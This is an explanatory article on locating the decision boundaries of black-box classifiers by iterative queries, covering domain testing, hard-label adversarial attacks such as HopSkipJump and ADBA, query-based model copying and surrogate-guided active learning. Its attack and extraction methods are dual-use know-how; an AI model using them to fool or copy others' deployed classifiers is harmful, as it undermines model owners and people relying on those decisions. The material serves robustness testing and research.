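# Finding the decision boundaries of black-box classifiers by iterative test generation

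## What a decision boundary is and how tests can find it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Inputs that receive the same class form regions, and the decision boundary is where regions of different classes meet. Engineers choose this boundary when they write a classifier by hand, but when they train one on examples, the fitting procedure determines the boundary and nobody writes it down. Black-box boundary finding is a family of testing methods for locating the boundary without looking at the model's code or weights. The tester runs the model on an input and uses the output to choose the next input.

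Suppose a bank buys a credit model from a supplier who keeps its internals secret. The model has two inputs, the applicant's yearly income and existing debt. A tester enters an income of £40,000 and a debt of £5,000, and the model outputs "accept". When the tester raises the debt to £20,000, it outputs "refuse". These two runs show only that, at this income, the output changes somewhere between £5,000 and £20,000 of debt. It may change at £6,000 or at £19,000, or it may even change three times. At an income of £41,000, the model may switch to "refuse" at a lower debt than it does at £40,000, which would be odd in a credit model and which the bank would want to know before using it on customers. On a chart of income against debt, every point has one of two colours, one for each output, but the tester sees the colour only at the points already tried.

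### Classes, queries and boundary pairs

*Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) builds on their earlier paper, *Exploratory Datamorphic Testing of Classification Applications* (2020). It defines a classifier as a function P from an input space D to a set of classes G. For the credit model, D contains every combination of an income and a debt, and G contains "accept" and "refuse". Each input x has exactly one class, P(x), so the regions do not overlap and together fill D.

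A query is one execution of the model on one input. The usual measure of a boundary method's efficiency is the number of queries it makes, since each takes time and often money. A query that returns only the class gives the tester a hard label. Many models also return class scores, one number for each class, often a probability. Scores help because they can change before the class does. If the score for "accept" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as debt rises, a boundary is probably near, but the hard label stays the same until the input crosses it.

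It is safer to define a decision boundary by the change of class than by balanced scores. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes boundary inputs as those near the decision boundary where the class confidences are balanced, which works for a model that always picks the class with the highest score. But a lender might refuse anyone whose estimated probability of default exceeds 5%. The boundary is then at 5%, where the scores are far from balanced.

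The decision boundary, then, is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. In a continuous space these are the points that have inputs of at least two classes around them at every distance, however small. A tester has little hope of landing exactly on such a point and could not recognise it from a single output anyway. For this reason Zhu and Bayley work with pairs. A boundary pair consists of two inputs a and b such that

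P(a) ≠ P(b) and ‖a, b‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖a, b‖ is the distance between them and δ is a tolerance that the tester sets. (Zhu and Bayley call a set of such pairs a "Pareto front", a term that in optimisation means something else.) If the inputs vary continuously and the distance is the ordinary straight-line one, the class must change somewhere on the line from a to b, so some point of the border lies within δ of both. An accepted application with £12,000 of debt and a refused one with £12,100, at the same income, pin the border down to a stretch of £100. Many such pairs together make a boundary map.

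### The distance is a choice

Whether two inputs are close together depends on the distance function the tester chooses. Zhu and Bayley require only that the distance from any input to itself is zero, that distances are never negative and are the same in both directions, and that going through a third input is never shorter than going directly. Many functions meet these conditions, and which of them makes sense depends on the features.

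For continuous features, such as the acidity of a wine, Zhu and Bayley use Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. For whole-number features, such as a count of dependants, they add up the absolute differences. Categorical features, such as marital status or the colour of a mushroom's cap, can't be subtracted, so they count the features on which the two inputs differ. When an input mixes these kinds, they compute a distance for each kind and add the results.

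The type of feature limits how fine a map can get. The tester can shrink δ as far as the computer's arithmetic allows when features are continuous. But two different inputs with whole-number or categorical features are always at least 1 apart, so a pair at distance 1 is as exact as possible, and a δ of 0.5 would rule out every pair.

Differences in scale are more troublesome. One of the datasets in Zhu and Bayley's case studies describes bank customers who may give up their credit card, with 5 categorical features, 11 whole-number ones and 3 continuous ones. In the plain sum, a change of marital status counts as much as one extra unit of currency on the credit limit. Two quite different customers can then be 3 apart, while two who are identical except for a difference of 50 in their credit limits are 50 apart. Testers can rescale the features first, but they must use their knowledge of the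 domain to judge how large a difference in credit limit should count as much as a change of marital status.

Testers of ordinary programs also have to choose a distance. For these programs, *Automated black-box boundary value detection* recommends Euclidean distance for numerical inputs and string distances for more complex ones, including a measure that treats two texts as close if they compress well together. Two testers who use different distances can find different boundary pairs in the same model, so a boundary map should include the name of the distance used to make it.

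### Fixed, evenly spread and steered tests

Engineers usually evaluate a classifier with tests fixed in advance. They hold back some labelled examples from training, run the model on them and count how often it is right. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) calls accuracy on such a hold-out set a natural approach, but warns that relying on it in more complex settings may lead to models that generalise poorly. A hold-out set can also miss a border, because its examples lie wherever the data happened to fall. If it contains nobody with an income near £40,000 and a debt between £9,000 and £15,000, two credit models whose borders differ by £5,000 in that gap can have the same accuracy.

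A tester can instead spread the tests evenly over the input space, as adaptive random testing does. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) traces this method to a 2001 paper by Chen and colleagues. It is meant to find failures in ordinary software faster than purely random inputs would. Several researchers independently observed that inputs that cause failures tend to cluster in contiguous regions. If a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so a distant input is more likely to reveal a failure.

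In the original version of the method, the tester generates a handful of random candidates, measures the distance from each one to the nearest test already run, and runs the candidate with the largest distance. The tester then draws new candidates and repeats. Zhu and Bayley point out that the procedure doesn't use outputs, so a tester could generate the whole list of tests without running the software.

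Spreading test points evenly helps avoid missing a large region, but it takes many points to locate a border precisely. A thousand points spread evenly over a square are about a thirtieth of its side apart, so they locate a border to roughly that precision, and most of them are far from the border. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many points. More features make this much worse. The wine-quality models that Zhu and Bayley tested have 11 continuous inputs, and a thousand points spread over 11 dimensions amount to fewer than two levels per input.

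Steering uses the outputs of earlier queries to choose the next one. In the credit example, the tester already has "accept" at £5,000 of debt and "refuse" at £20,000, so the next query goes to the midpoint, £12,500. Whichever class comes back, one half of the interval will still have different classes at its two ends, and the tester keeps that half. Ten such queries narrow the interval from £15,000 to less than £15, where evenly spaced queries along the same line would need about a thousand. (Active learning, in which a learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, relies on similar feedback.) But steered queries gather around the borders that earlier queries revealed, so they can miss a small pocket of refusals in the middle of the accepted region. Zhu and Bayley therefore start their searches from randomly chosen inputs and steer from there.

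### From domain testing to exploratory testing

Software testers looked for errors at boundaries long before they had trained classifiers to test. Boundary value analysis, which Myers described in 1979, is based on the experience that programmers make mistakes there, for instance by writing "less than" where they meant "at most". The tester reads the specification, works out which groups of inputs the program should treat alike, and tests on either side of each boundary between groups. Testers had to figure out for themselves how to find these boundaries. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* reports that Myers himself thought it difficult to present a "cookbook" for the task.

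White and Cohen (1980) sought a more exact method in *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing*. The "if" statements in a program divide its input space into domains, one for each path through the code. Their method, domain testing, checks whether the borders of a domain are where they should be. Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann (1983) reprint the geometric argument in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology*, and the credit example can illustrate it.

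Suppose the bank had written its own program, with the rule "accept if debt is at most 0.3 times income". The border is a straight line that the tester can read from the code. The tester places two points, A and B, on the line, and a third point, C, between them but a tiny distance ε into the refused side. The program accepts A and B and refuses C. If the correct factor was 0.25, the program should have refused A and B. If it was 0.35, the program should have accepted C. If the correct line is tilted and crosses the coded one between A and B, the output for one of those two points is wrong. When all three outputs are right, the correct line must run within ε of the coded one between A and B. With n inputs, the same argument requires n points on the border and one off it, so the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Clarke, Hassell and Richardson (1982), in *A Close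 Look at Domain Testing*, state the aim as showing that the boundary is correct within an acceptable error bound.

Researchers disagreed for some time about whether testing at borders finds more faults than random testing. Hamlet and Taylor reported in 1990 that random testing did as well or better. In 1997, Reid compared the techniques on a real software project and found that boundary value analysis was more effective.

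None of this carries over directly to a trained model, because the construction needs a line to start from and the tester has none. A neural network's code is generic arithmetic, and its borders depend on a great many fitted numbers. A small decision tree has readable thresholds, but only someone with access to the model can read them. The tester has no intended border to start from either, because people train classifiers on data for which they cannot write the rule. For example, another of Zhu and Bayley's datasets comes from a field guide to mushrooms, which states that no simple rule determines whether a mushroom is edible.

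Domain testing in its basic form also assumes that a wrong border and the correct one are both straight, which doesn't hold for trained models. Zhu and Bayley took a hand-coded classifier with known borders, sampled 5,000 random points from it and trained various models on them. The trained models' borders differed from the known ones in complicated ways and looked little like a line shifted or tilted by a programmer's mistake.

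The missing step came from exploratory testing, a more informal tradition in which testers use what they learn from each test to choose the next one. Elisabeth Hendrickson, a writer on the practice, named this choice "steering". Bach (2015), in *History of Definitions of ET*, dates the first known use of the term "exploratory testing" to Cem Kaner's 1988 book *Testing Computer Software*. Kaner (2004), in *How Many Lightbulbs to Change a Tester?*, recalled starting the book in 1983 to foster rebellion against some accepted beliefs about testing. He held that testers must be able to work well without an authoritative specification, which is the position of anyone testing a trained model. O'Reilly's *Essential Elements of Exploratory Testing* quotes Bach's short definition from 2003: "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution".

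For decades, testers did exploratory testing mostly by hand, relying on their experience. Zhu and Bayley narrowed its goal to finding the borders between classes, which let them write algorithms that use the results so far to choose the next test.

### Locating a border and judging it

A test oracle is a person, specification or rule that determines whether an output is correct. Domain testing needs one at every step. Points A, B and C expose an error only if somebody can say whether each applicant should have got the loan, and White and colleagues listed having such an oracle among their important assumptions.

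Finding a border doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, because the condition P(a) ≠ P(b) only compares two outputs of the same model. Zhu and Bayley note that their strategies need neither manual labels nor any form of oracle, so a computer can run thousands of queries unattended.

A boundary pair is not in itself an error. Even a flawless credit model would accept one applicant and refuse another with £100 more debt, because it has to set the limit somewhere. Suppose a search finds that the limit is £12,050 of debt for an income of £40,000 but £11,000 for an income of £41,000. Checking whether £12,050 is the right limit requires the bank's lending policy or its repayment records. Recognising that the drop to £11,000 is suspect requires only the general rule that a higher income should not lower the permitted debt. That rule is still an oracle, though a partial one, and it comes from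 outside the model.

Two of Zhu and Bayley's models of bank customers are an extreme case. Both are support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) that put every customer in the class of those who keep their card, and none of the three search strategies that Zhu and Bayley tried found a border. The searches needed no oracle to return that result, but calling it a fault requires outside knowledge that some customers do leave.

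## Measuring how far an input is from the boundary, and in which direction

Halving, also called bisection or binary search, means testing the midpoint between two differently classified inputs, keeping the half whose ends still differ, and repeating. It finds a border point along one line, but there may be a nearer one along another. Suppose the bank's model accepts an applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £11,000. If the tester raises only the debt, the output changes at £12,050, so this border point is £1,050 away. But if the model refuses an applicant with the same debt and an income of £39,700, the border is at most £300 away.

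The distance from an input to its nearest border point is a common measure of robustness, since any smaller change leaves the class as it was. (The nearest border point can also help explain a decision to the person it affects.) For an input x, the task is to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to P(x′) ≠ P(x),

using hard labels alone. Most of the methods come from security research, where they go by the name of "decision-based attacks", because an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different class is a weakness someone could exploit. The owner of a model can run the same search to measure how large that weakness is. An untargeted search accepts any other class, while a targeted one requires a particular class and so can never find a shorter distance.

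### From one border point to a nearer one

An early method, the Boundary Attack of 2018, takes a random walk along the boundary. It starts from an input in a different class from the original input and proposes small random changes that bring it closer to the original. It keeps a change if the class still differs from the original's. Otherwise it discards the change, along with the information from that query about the boundary's position.

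Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a use for both kinds of result. Their search repeats a cycle:

1. Halve between the original input and an input of another class, and keep the end on the far side of the border.
2. Take many tiny random steps from that point and query the model after each one.
3. Average the steps to estimate the direction at right angles to the border, and move that way, further into the other class.
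4. Halve back towards the original input, which gives a new border point.

For step 3, let u₁ to u_B be B random directions of length 1, and let δ be the length of a probe. The estimate at the border point z is

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(z + δu_b) · u_b,

where φ is +1 if the class differs from the original's and −1 if it is the same. A probe that lands on the far side counts as it is, and a probe that lands on the near side counts in reverse. After this reversal, every probe on a straight border points at least slightly towards the far side. The sideways parts are as likely to point one way as the other, so they tend to cancel.

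Take a model with two numerical features, x and y, that outputs class A when 0.6x + 0.8y is below 6 and class B otherwise. The tester wants the distance from (0, 0), which is in class A. The answer is 6, at the point (3.6, 4.8), and the direction at right angles to the border is (0.6, 0.8), but the tester knows none of this. Halving along the x-axis leads to the border point (10, 0), at distance 10. The tester then sends out four probes of length 0.01:

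| Direction of probe | Class | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | B | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | B | +1 | (0, 1) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | B | +1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | A | −1 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The average contribution is (0.3, 0.6), which is about 10 degrees off the true direction. In round t, HopSkipJump first tries a step as long as the current distance divided by √t, and shortens it if it doesn't end in another class. The first step here is therefore 10 long and leads to about (14.5, 8.9), in class B. Halving between that point and (0, 0) gives a border point near (5.5, 3.4), at distance 6.44. (The error in the direction happened to help: the exact direction would have given 6.71 in this round.)

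### How many probes a direction needs

Halving never ends exactly on the border, so the probes have to be long enough to cross the remaining gap. They also have to be short enough that the border is nearly straight over their length. This is harder with many features, because a random direction is then almost at right angles to any given direction. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a random probe of length 1 typically moves only about 1/390 towards or away from the border. For an input with d numbers, Chen and colleagues set the probe length to 1/d of the current distance and keep halving until the gap is about 1/d^1.5 of that distance. A typical probe then moves towards or away from the border by about the width of the remaining gap. For the 224 × 224 image, each search by halving takes about 26 queries.

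If most probes still land on one side, the method subtracts the average weight from every weight. For example, if 90 of 100 probes return +1 and the other 10 return −1, the average is 0.8, so the weights become 0.2 and −1.8. The 10 probes then have the same total weight as the 90, but with the opposite sign.

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average as the probes shrink, if the border is smooth. Let S be the difference between the class scores, which is zero on the border and which the tester never observes. The cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true direction is at least

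1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where ∇S is the gradient of S and L limits how fast that gradient changes. The second term vanishes as δ goes to zero.

An estimate of the direction that is right on average can still be far off when there are few probes. On a straight border in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true directions after B probes is typically about √(m/(m + 1/B)), with m = 2/(πd). For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, d is 3,072, and 100 probes give a direction about 82 degrees off, which is little better than a useless estimate at 90 degrees. Getting within 45 degrees takes about 4,800 probes. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) likewise finds, in its theory of straight borders, that learning the direction is infeasible if the number of queries grows more slowly than the dimension, although an estimator's expected value can still be close to the true direction.

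The search still works because an estimate only slightly aligned with the right direction helps in every round. HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in the first round and 100√t in round t, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds on a small colour image. Drawing the probes from a space with fewer dimensions, such as the space of smooth, low-frequency patterns, can save queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) credits this approach to the Query Efficient Boundary Attack. With 200 dimensions, 100 probes give an estimate within about 60 degrees of the best direction in that space, though the boundary's true direction may lie partly outside it.

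### Reading the measured distance

Every point the search returns is one that the classifier assigns to a different class from the input, so the measured distance is an upper bound on the true one. A search that stops early makes the model look more robust than it is.

The effect can be large. Chen and colleagues ran untargeted searches on ResNets, a common type of image network, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. These are the median Euclidean distances they found:

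| Images | Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet (larger photos, 1,000 classes) | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, the distance found after 1,000 queries was almost twelve times the distance found after 20,000, and the search had still not converged after 25,000. Distances for two models are comparable only if both searches used the same number of queries, and preferably if both distances had levelled off.

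With enough queries, hard labels can give as tight a measurement as access to the model's internals. Chen and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained on deliberately altered images to make it robust. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, HopSkipJump changed the class of 11.0% of the images with 50,000 queries per image, compared with 7.4% for a standard method that uses the model's gradients.

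### Local minima, steps and noise

The convergence proof for HopSkipJump assumes a smooth border and exact directions. Even then, it guarantees only that the search approaches a point where the line from the input meets the border at right angles, and there can be several such points. For example, suppose a decision tree outputs B when x > 5 or y > 3, and A otherwise. For the input (0, 0), the nearest border point is (0, 3), at distance 3. A search that starts from (5, 1) correctly estimates that the border there is perpendicular to the x-axis. It returns to the border at about (5, 0.5) and settles at (5, 0), at distance 5, because its probes are too short to reach the other face of the border. Repeating the search from several different starting inputs and keeping the smallest distance reduces this risk, but the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of starts.

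The theory also doesn't cover tree models, because their scores change in jumps and have no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues still tested a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, on digit images that the model first turned into pure black and white. The cut-off was 0.5, and for over 91% of the pixels, a change smaller than 0.4 had no effect on the forest. HopSkipJump still reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was at 5 after 25,000. So although smoothness is sufficient for the method, it doesn't seem to be necessary.

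Halving can become unstable when a classifier's outputs are random. One defence classifies many random points around an input and takes a majority vote, so an input near the boundary can get different classes on different runs. Against this defence, Chen and colleagues had to stop halving at a coarser tolerance of 0.01.

### Curved borders and the semicircular search

On a sharply curved boundary, a direction that is right at one point is wrong a short distance away. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimated curvature from hard labels by fitting circular arcs between successive boundary points. Across several distances from the input, the average logarithm of the curvature ranged from −0.63 to 1.58 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and from −3.41 to −0.74 for seven robustly trained classifiers of the same design. The assumption that the boundary is straight therefore fits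 robust models better than ordinary ones.

A later method called CGBA copes with curvature by doing a binary search along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original input to the current border point. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that this path meets the border whatever the border's curvature, because one end has the original class and the other does not. Every other point on the arc is also nearer to the input than the current border point is.

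If the border is straight, the arc crosses it at the nearest point, because any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. In the two-feature example, the semicircle from (0, 0) to (10, 0) passes through (3.6, 4.8), so one search finds the nearest point exactly.

With more features, the tester must first choose the plane in which to draw the semicircle, and CGBA uses the estimated direction for this. Sun compared such estimates on CIFAR-10 with a second estimate from 100 probes confined to the chosen plane. The two differed by about 48 degrees when the search began with 10 probes, and by 38 degrees when it began with 40. Sun suggests that the estimate is still useful because it points towards the large region of the other class. Adding curvature to the search reduced the average distance after 1,000 queries only slightly, from 63.9 to 62.8, in targeted searches on ImageNet.

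### Comparing directions without measuring them

Another family of methods searches for the direction from the input with the shortest distance to a class change, without probing around the boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes one such method, Sign-OPT, which uses only whether this distance grows or shrinks when the direction changes slightly. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds acceleration techniques from numerical optimisation.

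Measuring the distance along one direction to within 0.001 takes about ten halving queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADBA* that a tester can choose the better of two directions without measuring either distance. Suppose the boundary lies at 0.31 in one direction and 0.22 in the other. The tester tries both directions at 0.5, and the class changes in both. At 0.25, the class changes only in the second direction, which is better because the boundary is closer. This comparison takes four queries.

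The expected number of queries per comparison is also four if the two distances are independent and the trial distance is at their median. Each direction then has an even chance of changing the class, so the two results differ half the time and a comparison takes two trials on average, with two queries each. Distances in real models are not independent, but Wang and colleagues measured between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round on six ImageNet classifiers. When they used the midpoint of the remaining interval instead of an estimated median, they measured 4.3 to 4.8.

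In the ADBA experiments, distance was the largest change to any one pixel, and each search stopped as soon as that was 0.05 or less. ADBA reached this limit for at least 99.5% of images, with an average of 198 to 686 queries depending on the model. RayS, a similar method that halves the search interval exactly, averaged 470 to 1,244. HopSkipJump reached the limit for at most 30% of images within 10,000 queries. But a search that stops at 0.05 shows only that the boundary is at least that close. To rank two models that both fail at 0.05, a tester would have to continue the search to smaller changes.

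### Tables with categorical features

Categorical features cause problems at every step of the cycle, because there is no tiny step away from "married" and no midpoint between "married" and "divorced". In *Boundary on the Table* (2025), Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues designed a hard-label search for tables that mix categories and numbers. It relies on SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output.

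The search begins with an expansion phase, which picks features at random, favouring those with large SHAP values, and changes them by growing amounts until the class changes. Numeric features stay within their valid ranges, and categorical features take only valid values. The search then bisects between the last input with the old class and the first with a new one. For categorical features, it orders the categories by SHAP value and rounds each intermediate value to the nearest real category. Finally, it moves one feature at a time back towards its original value and keeps each move that preserves the new class. The result is only locally minimal, because no single move of this kind improves it but a different combination of changes might be smaller.

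Kazoom and colleagues tested eight models, including tree ensembles and TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained for small tables, on five datasets. In targeted searches, between 95% and 100% of attempts succeeded within ten iterations. On a credit card approval dataset, searches on seven of the eight models took an average of ten iterations, the maximum allowed. These figures can't be compared with those of HopSkipJump or ADBA because an iteration is not the same as a query. Their bound on queries also excludes the model runs needed to compute the SHAP values.

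The distance is poorly suited to comparing models because it weights each squared difference by the feature's SHAP value, which comes from the model under test. The same change to the same applicant can therefore count as large in one model and small in another. Success rates above 95% show that a class change can usually be found, but a tester would need a distance with fixed weights to determine which model is more robust.

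### Distances as labels for a copy of the model

Distances can also help map the whole border. In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, Jiménez and Pujol (2026) used queries to train a copy that would replace a model whose training data and internals were unavailable. They trained the copy on signed distances instead of hard labels. An input's signed distance is its distance to the nearest input of the other class, positive in one class and negative in the other. It changes gradually even across the border, where the hard label jumps. If two inputs are a distance r apart, their signed distances differ by at most 2r.

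One algorithm estimates an input's distance from the decision boundary by sampling, without estimating the direction. It treats each input separately. It scatters m points around the input, moves to the nearest one with a different class, and scatters a smaller cloud of points there. After k rounds, it records the distance from the original input to the final point. For n inputs, this takes up to n(km + 1) queries to the classifier.

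The second algorithm shares queries between neighbours. Around each of c centres, it scatters a small inner cloud of p points and a wider outer cloud of q points, and queries the classifier on all of them. For each inner point, it records the distance to the nearest outer point of the other class, or the outer radius if there is none. This takes c(p + q) queries. To label 10,000 inputs with clouds of 100 points and five rounds, the first algorithm needs up to 5,010,000 queries, while the second needs 20,000 if it groups the inputs around 100 centres.

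Jiménez and Pujol copied random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on six datasets, using a million points labelled by the second algorithm. They compared copies trained on signed distances with copies trained on class labels:

| Type of copy | Change in errors on real test data | Change in disagreements with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | −7.5% | +3.8% |
| Medium neural network | −7.0% | +7.7% |
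| Large neural network | −16.6% | +6.0% |
| Boosted trees | +0.9% | +59.8% |

The neural copies classified real data better but followed the original less closely. Distance labels smooth out small irregularities in the boundary, which improves accuracy where the original had overfitted its training data. A tester may be looking for those irregularities, so a copy that removes them is a worse map of the boundary. With fewer points, distance labels also tended to improve agreement with the original. Raising the distance to a power between 0 (class labels) and 1 (plain distance), or even above 1, helped too. At the best power, the neural copies disagreed with the original 1.6% to 4.2% less than copies trained on class labels, though this comparison favors the method because the power was chosen after seeing the results.

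The estimates get worse as the number of features grows. On the datasets with two features, the copies' predicted distances were off by 0.04 or less on average. With 30 features the average error was almost 0.3, and with 60 it was between 0.44 and 0.50. Jiménez and Pujol took the first algorithm's output as the true distance in this test. In 60 dimensions, a random cloud is unlikely to contain a point close to the nearest border point, so these reference values are also uncertain.

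## Choosing the next test with a surrogate model

Jiménez and Pujol queried a million points before fitting their copy of the classifier. A tester can instead fit a copy after a few dozen queries, use it to pick the next input, and refit it when the output comes back. A copy used this way is called a surrogate model. Running it takes little compute, so the tester can try it on thousands of inputs and query the real classifier only on the one that looks most informative.

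A surrogate model uses the results of every query so far, so a refusal at an income of £40,000 also helps to estimate where the border lies at an income of £45,000. Halving keeps only the two ends of an interval, and HopSkipJump discards its probes once it has averaged them.

### The loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. Query the model on a small set of inputs spread over the input space.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
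3. Generate many candidate inputs and score each one with the surrogate.
4. Query the model on the candidate with the highest score, or on a batch of high-scoring ones.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the budget has run out or a stopping rule applies.

The last surrogate serves as the boundary map. In *Quantifying Local Model Validity using Active Learning*, Lämmle, Bogoclu and colleagues (2024) started with 80 queries for a problem with eight inputs and added 400 more, choosing each from 40,000 candidates. They also propose stopping when the average probability that the surrogate misclassifies a candidate falls below a set level. That probability comes from the surrogate itself, so a bad surrogate can end the search too early.

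If the classifier under test returns only hard labels, the natural surrogate is another classifier. If it returns class scores, the tester can fit a regression model to the scores and place the border where the predicted score crosses a threshold. But Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) warn in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* that regression can struggle when the output jumps at the border, because a smooth surrogate blurs the jump. They worked on simulations of physical systems that switch abruptly from one behaviour to another, but a decision tree's scores jump in the same way.

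### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest scoring rule picks the candidate closest to the surrogate's border. A support vector machine computes a number f(x) whose sign gives the class and whose size tends to grow with distance from the border, so the tester queries the candidate with the smallest |f(x)|. If the surrogate outputs probabilities for two classes, the tester queries the candidate whose probability is closest to 0.5. For example, if the surrogate gives three loan applicants a 93%, a 55% and a 20% chance of acceptance, the tester queries the applicant at 55%, because the surrogate's prediction is least certain there.

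With one feature and one border, this rule amounts to repeatedly halving the interval between the closest accepted and refused inputs. A simple support vector machine puts its border at the midpoint of that interval, and the rule queries that point. With more features, the surrogate's border is a line or surface of equally uncertain inputs, and the rule doesn't specify which to query. This has the well-known effect, described by Betti and colleagues, of clustering the queries on one stretch of the border and leaving others untested.

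### Query by committee

Another rule uses several surrogates and queries the input on which they disagree most. The tester can make the surrogates differ by fitting each to a different random part of the results. If five surrogates vote 5–0 for "accept" on an input, querying it will probably confirm their prediction, so the tester can expect to learn more from an input with a 3–2 vote. The rule works even with surrogates that give no probabilities.

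Walkinshaw and Fraser (2017), in *Uncertainty-Driven Black-Box Test Data Generation*, brought this idea to software testing. Their surrogates were formulas evolved by genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate formulas and keeps those that best reproduce the outputs seen so far. In each round, the best formulas formed the committee and predicted the outputs for 1,000 random inputs. The five inputs whose predictions varied most became new tests.

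They measured spread by the mean absolute deviation, because a single formula with an extreme prediction could inflate the standard deviation. Extreme predictions were still a problem in their worked example, a body mass index calculator. Two of the three candidate inputs had spreads of about 4, but the third had a spread of 1.8 × 10³⁰. Its height value was −62.41 metres, which made an exponential term in one of the formulas extremely large. The rule chose this input, although no real user could supply it.

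The evaluation covered eight functions from two Java libraries. Walkinshaw and Fraser planted small faults in the code and counted how many each set of tests detected after 60 rounds, starting from the libraries' own tests:

| Function | Committee | Random | Adaptive random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function | 447.50 | 442.83 | 442.93 |
| Binomial coefficient | 30.53 | 29.03 | 29.20 |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | 55.93 | 51.20 | 50.07 |
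| Error function | 190.52 | 188.62 | 189.33 |
| Gamma function | 208.23 | 206.90 | 205.60 |
| Romberg integration | 87.77 | 87.63 | 87.46 |
| Period to weeks | 304.95 | 249.52 | 271.58 |
| Days between dates | 72.13 | 50.00 | 49.53 |

The committee had the highest mean every time, but its gain over both alternatives was statistically significant only on the first four functions, where it was between about 1% and 12%. The large gain on "period to weeks" came mostly from one exceptional run, and the median there matched that of adaptive random testing. Each method ran the same number of tests, but the comparison excluded the time needed to evolve the formulas. A tester with a fast program could run many more random tests in that time.

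These functions return numbers, and the experiment scored the loop by how many faults it detected. The results therefore support using the loop to choose tests, but they don't measure how well it locates decision boundaries.

### Gaussian processes and the straddle rule

Uncertainty sampling ignores how much evidence lies behind a prediction. A surrogate may predict 0.5 in the middle of many queries, or because it has no data nearby. A Gaussian process keeps the two cases apart. For each input x it gives a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which expresses how far off the prediction may be. It assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, and a setting known as the length scale determines how quickly this similarity fades with distance. Close to an input that the tester has queried, σ is small. Far from all queries, μ returns to a general average and σ grows to its maximum.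 (Formally, the outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution.)

For a classifier with class scores, the Gaussian process can model the score for "accept", with the border at a threshold t. Bryan, Wasserman and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning for Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, introduced a rule for choosing queries near such a threshold, the straddle rule. It picks the candidate with the highest value of

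1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − t|.

A candidate scores well if its uncertainty is large or its prediction is close to the threshold. Take t = 0.5 and two candidates:

| μ | σ | 1.96σ | Distance from t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.196 | 0 | 0.196 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.784 | 0.3 | 0.484 |

Uncertainty sampling would pick the candidate with a prediction of 0.5. The straddle rule picks the one at 0.8, because its true score could easily be below 0.5 and the tester knows little about that region. If nearby queries later reduce its σ to 0.1 and the prediction stays at 0.8, its straddle score falls to −0.104 and the rule picks a different candidate.

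The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The score is positive exactly when this 95% interval contains the threshold. When the score is negative, the input has less than a 2.5% chance of belonging to the other class, according to the surrogate.

Bryan and colleagues used their methods to find which values of seven cosmological parameters fit the observations, and cut the computation by a factor of about ten. *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) later applied the rule to choose which settings of a robot's skill to try. It points out that learning where a function crosses a threshold is a different aim from learning all its values or finding its maximum. Queries far above the threshold improve the overall fit but do little to show where the function crosses it.

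### Level-set estimation

The straddle rule came without a proof that it works. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) proves that a closely related algorithm does. That algorithm sorts a finite set of candidates into those above and those below the threshold, and stops when it has sorted them all.

After each query, the algorithm computes an interval from μ − wσ to μ + wσ for every unsorted candidate, where w is a chosen weight. It then intersects this interval with the candidate's earlier ones, so the interval never grows. If the whole interval is above the threshold t, within a tolerance ε, the candidate goes into the upper set. If the whole interval is below t, within the same tolerance, the candidate goes into the lower set. Suppose t = 0.5 and w = 3. A candidate with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.08 has the interval 0.56 to 1.04 and goes into the upper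 set. One with μ = 0.6 and the same σ has the interval 0.36 to 0.84 and stays unsorted.

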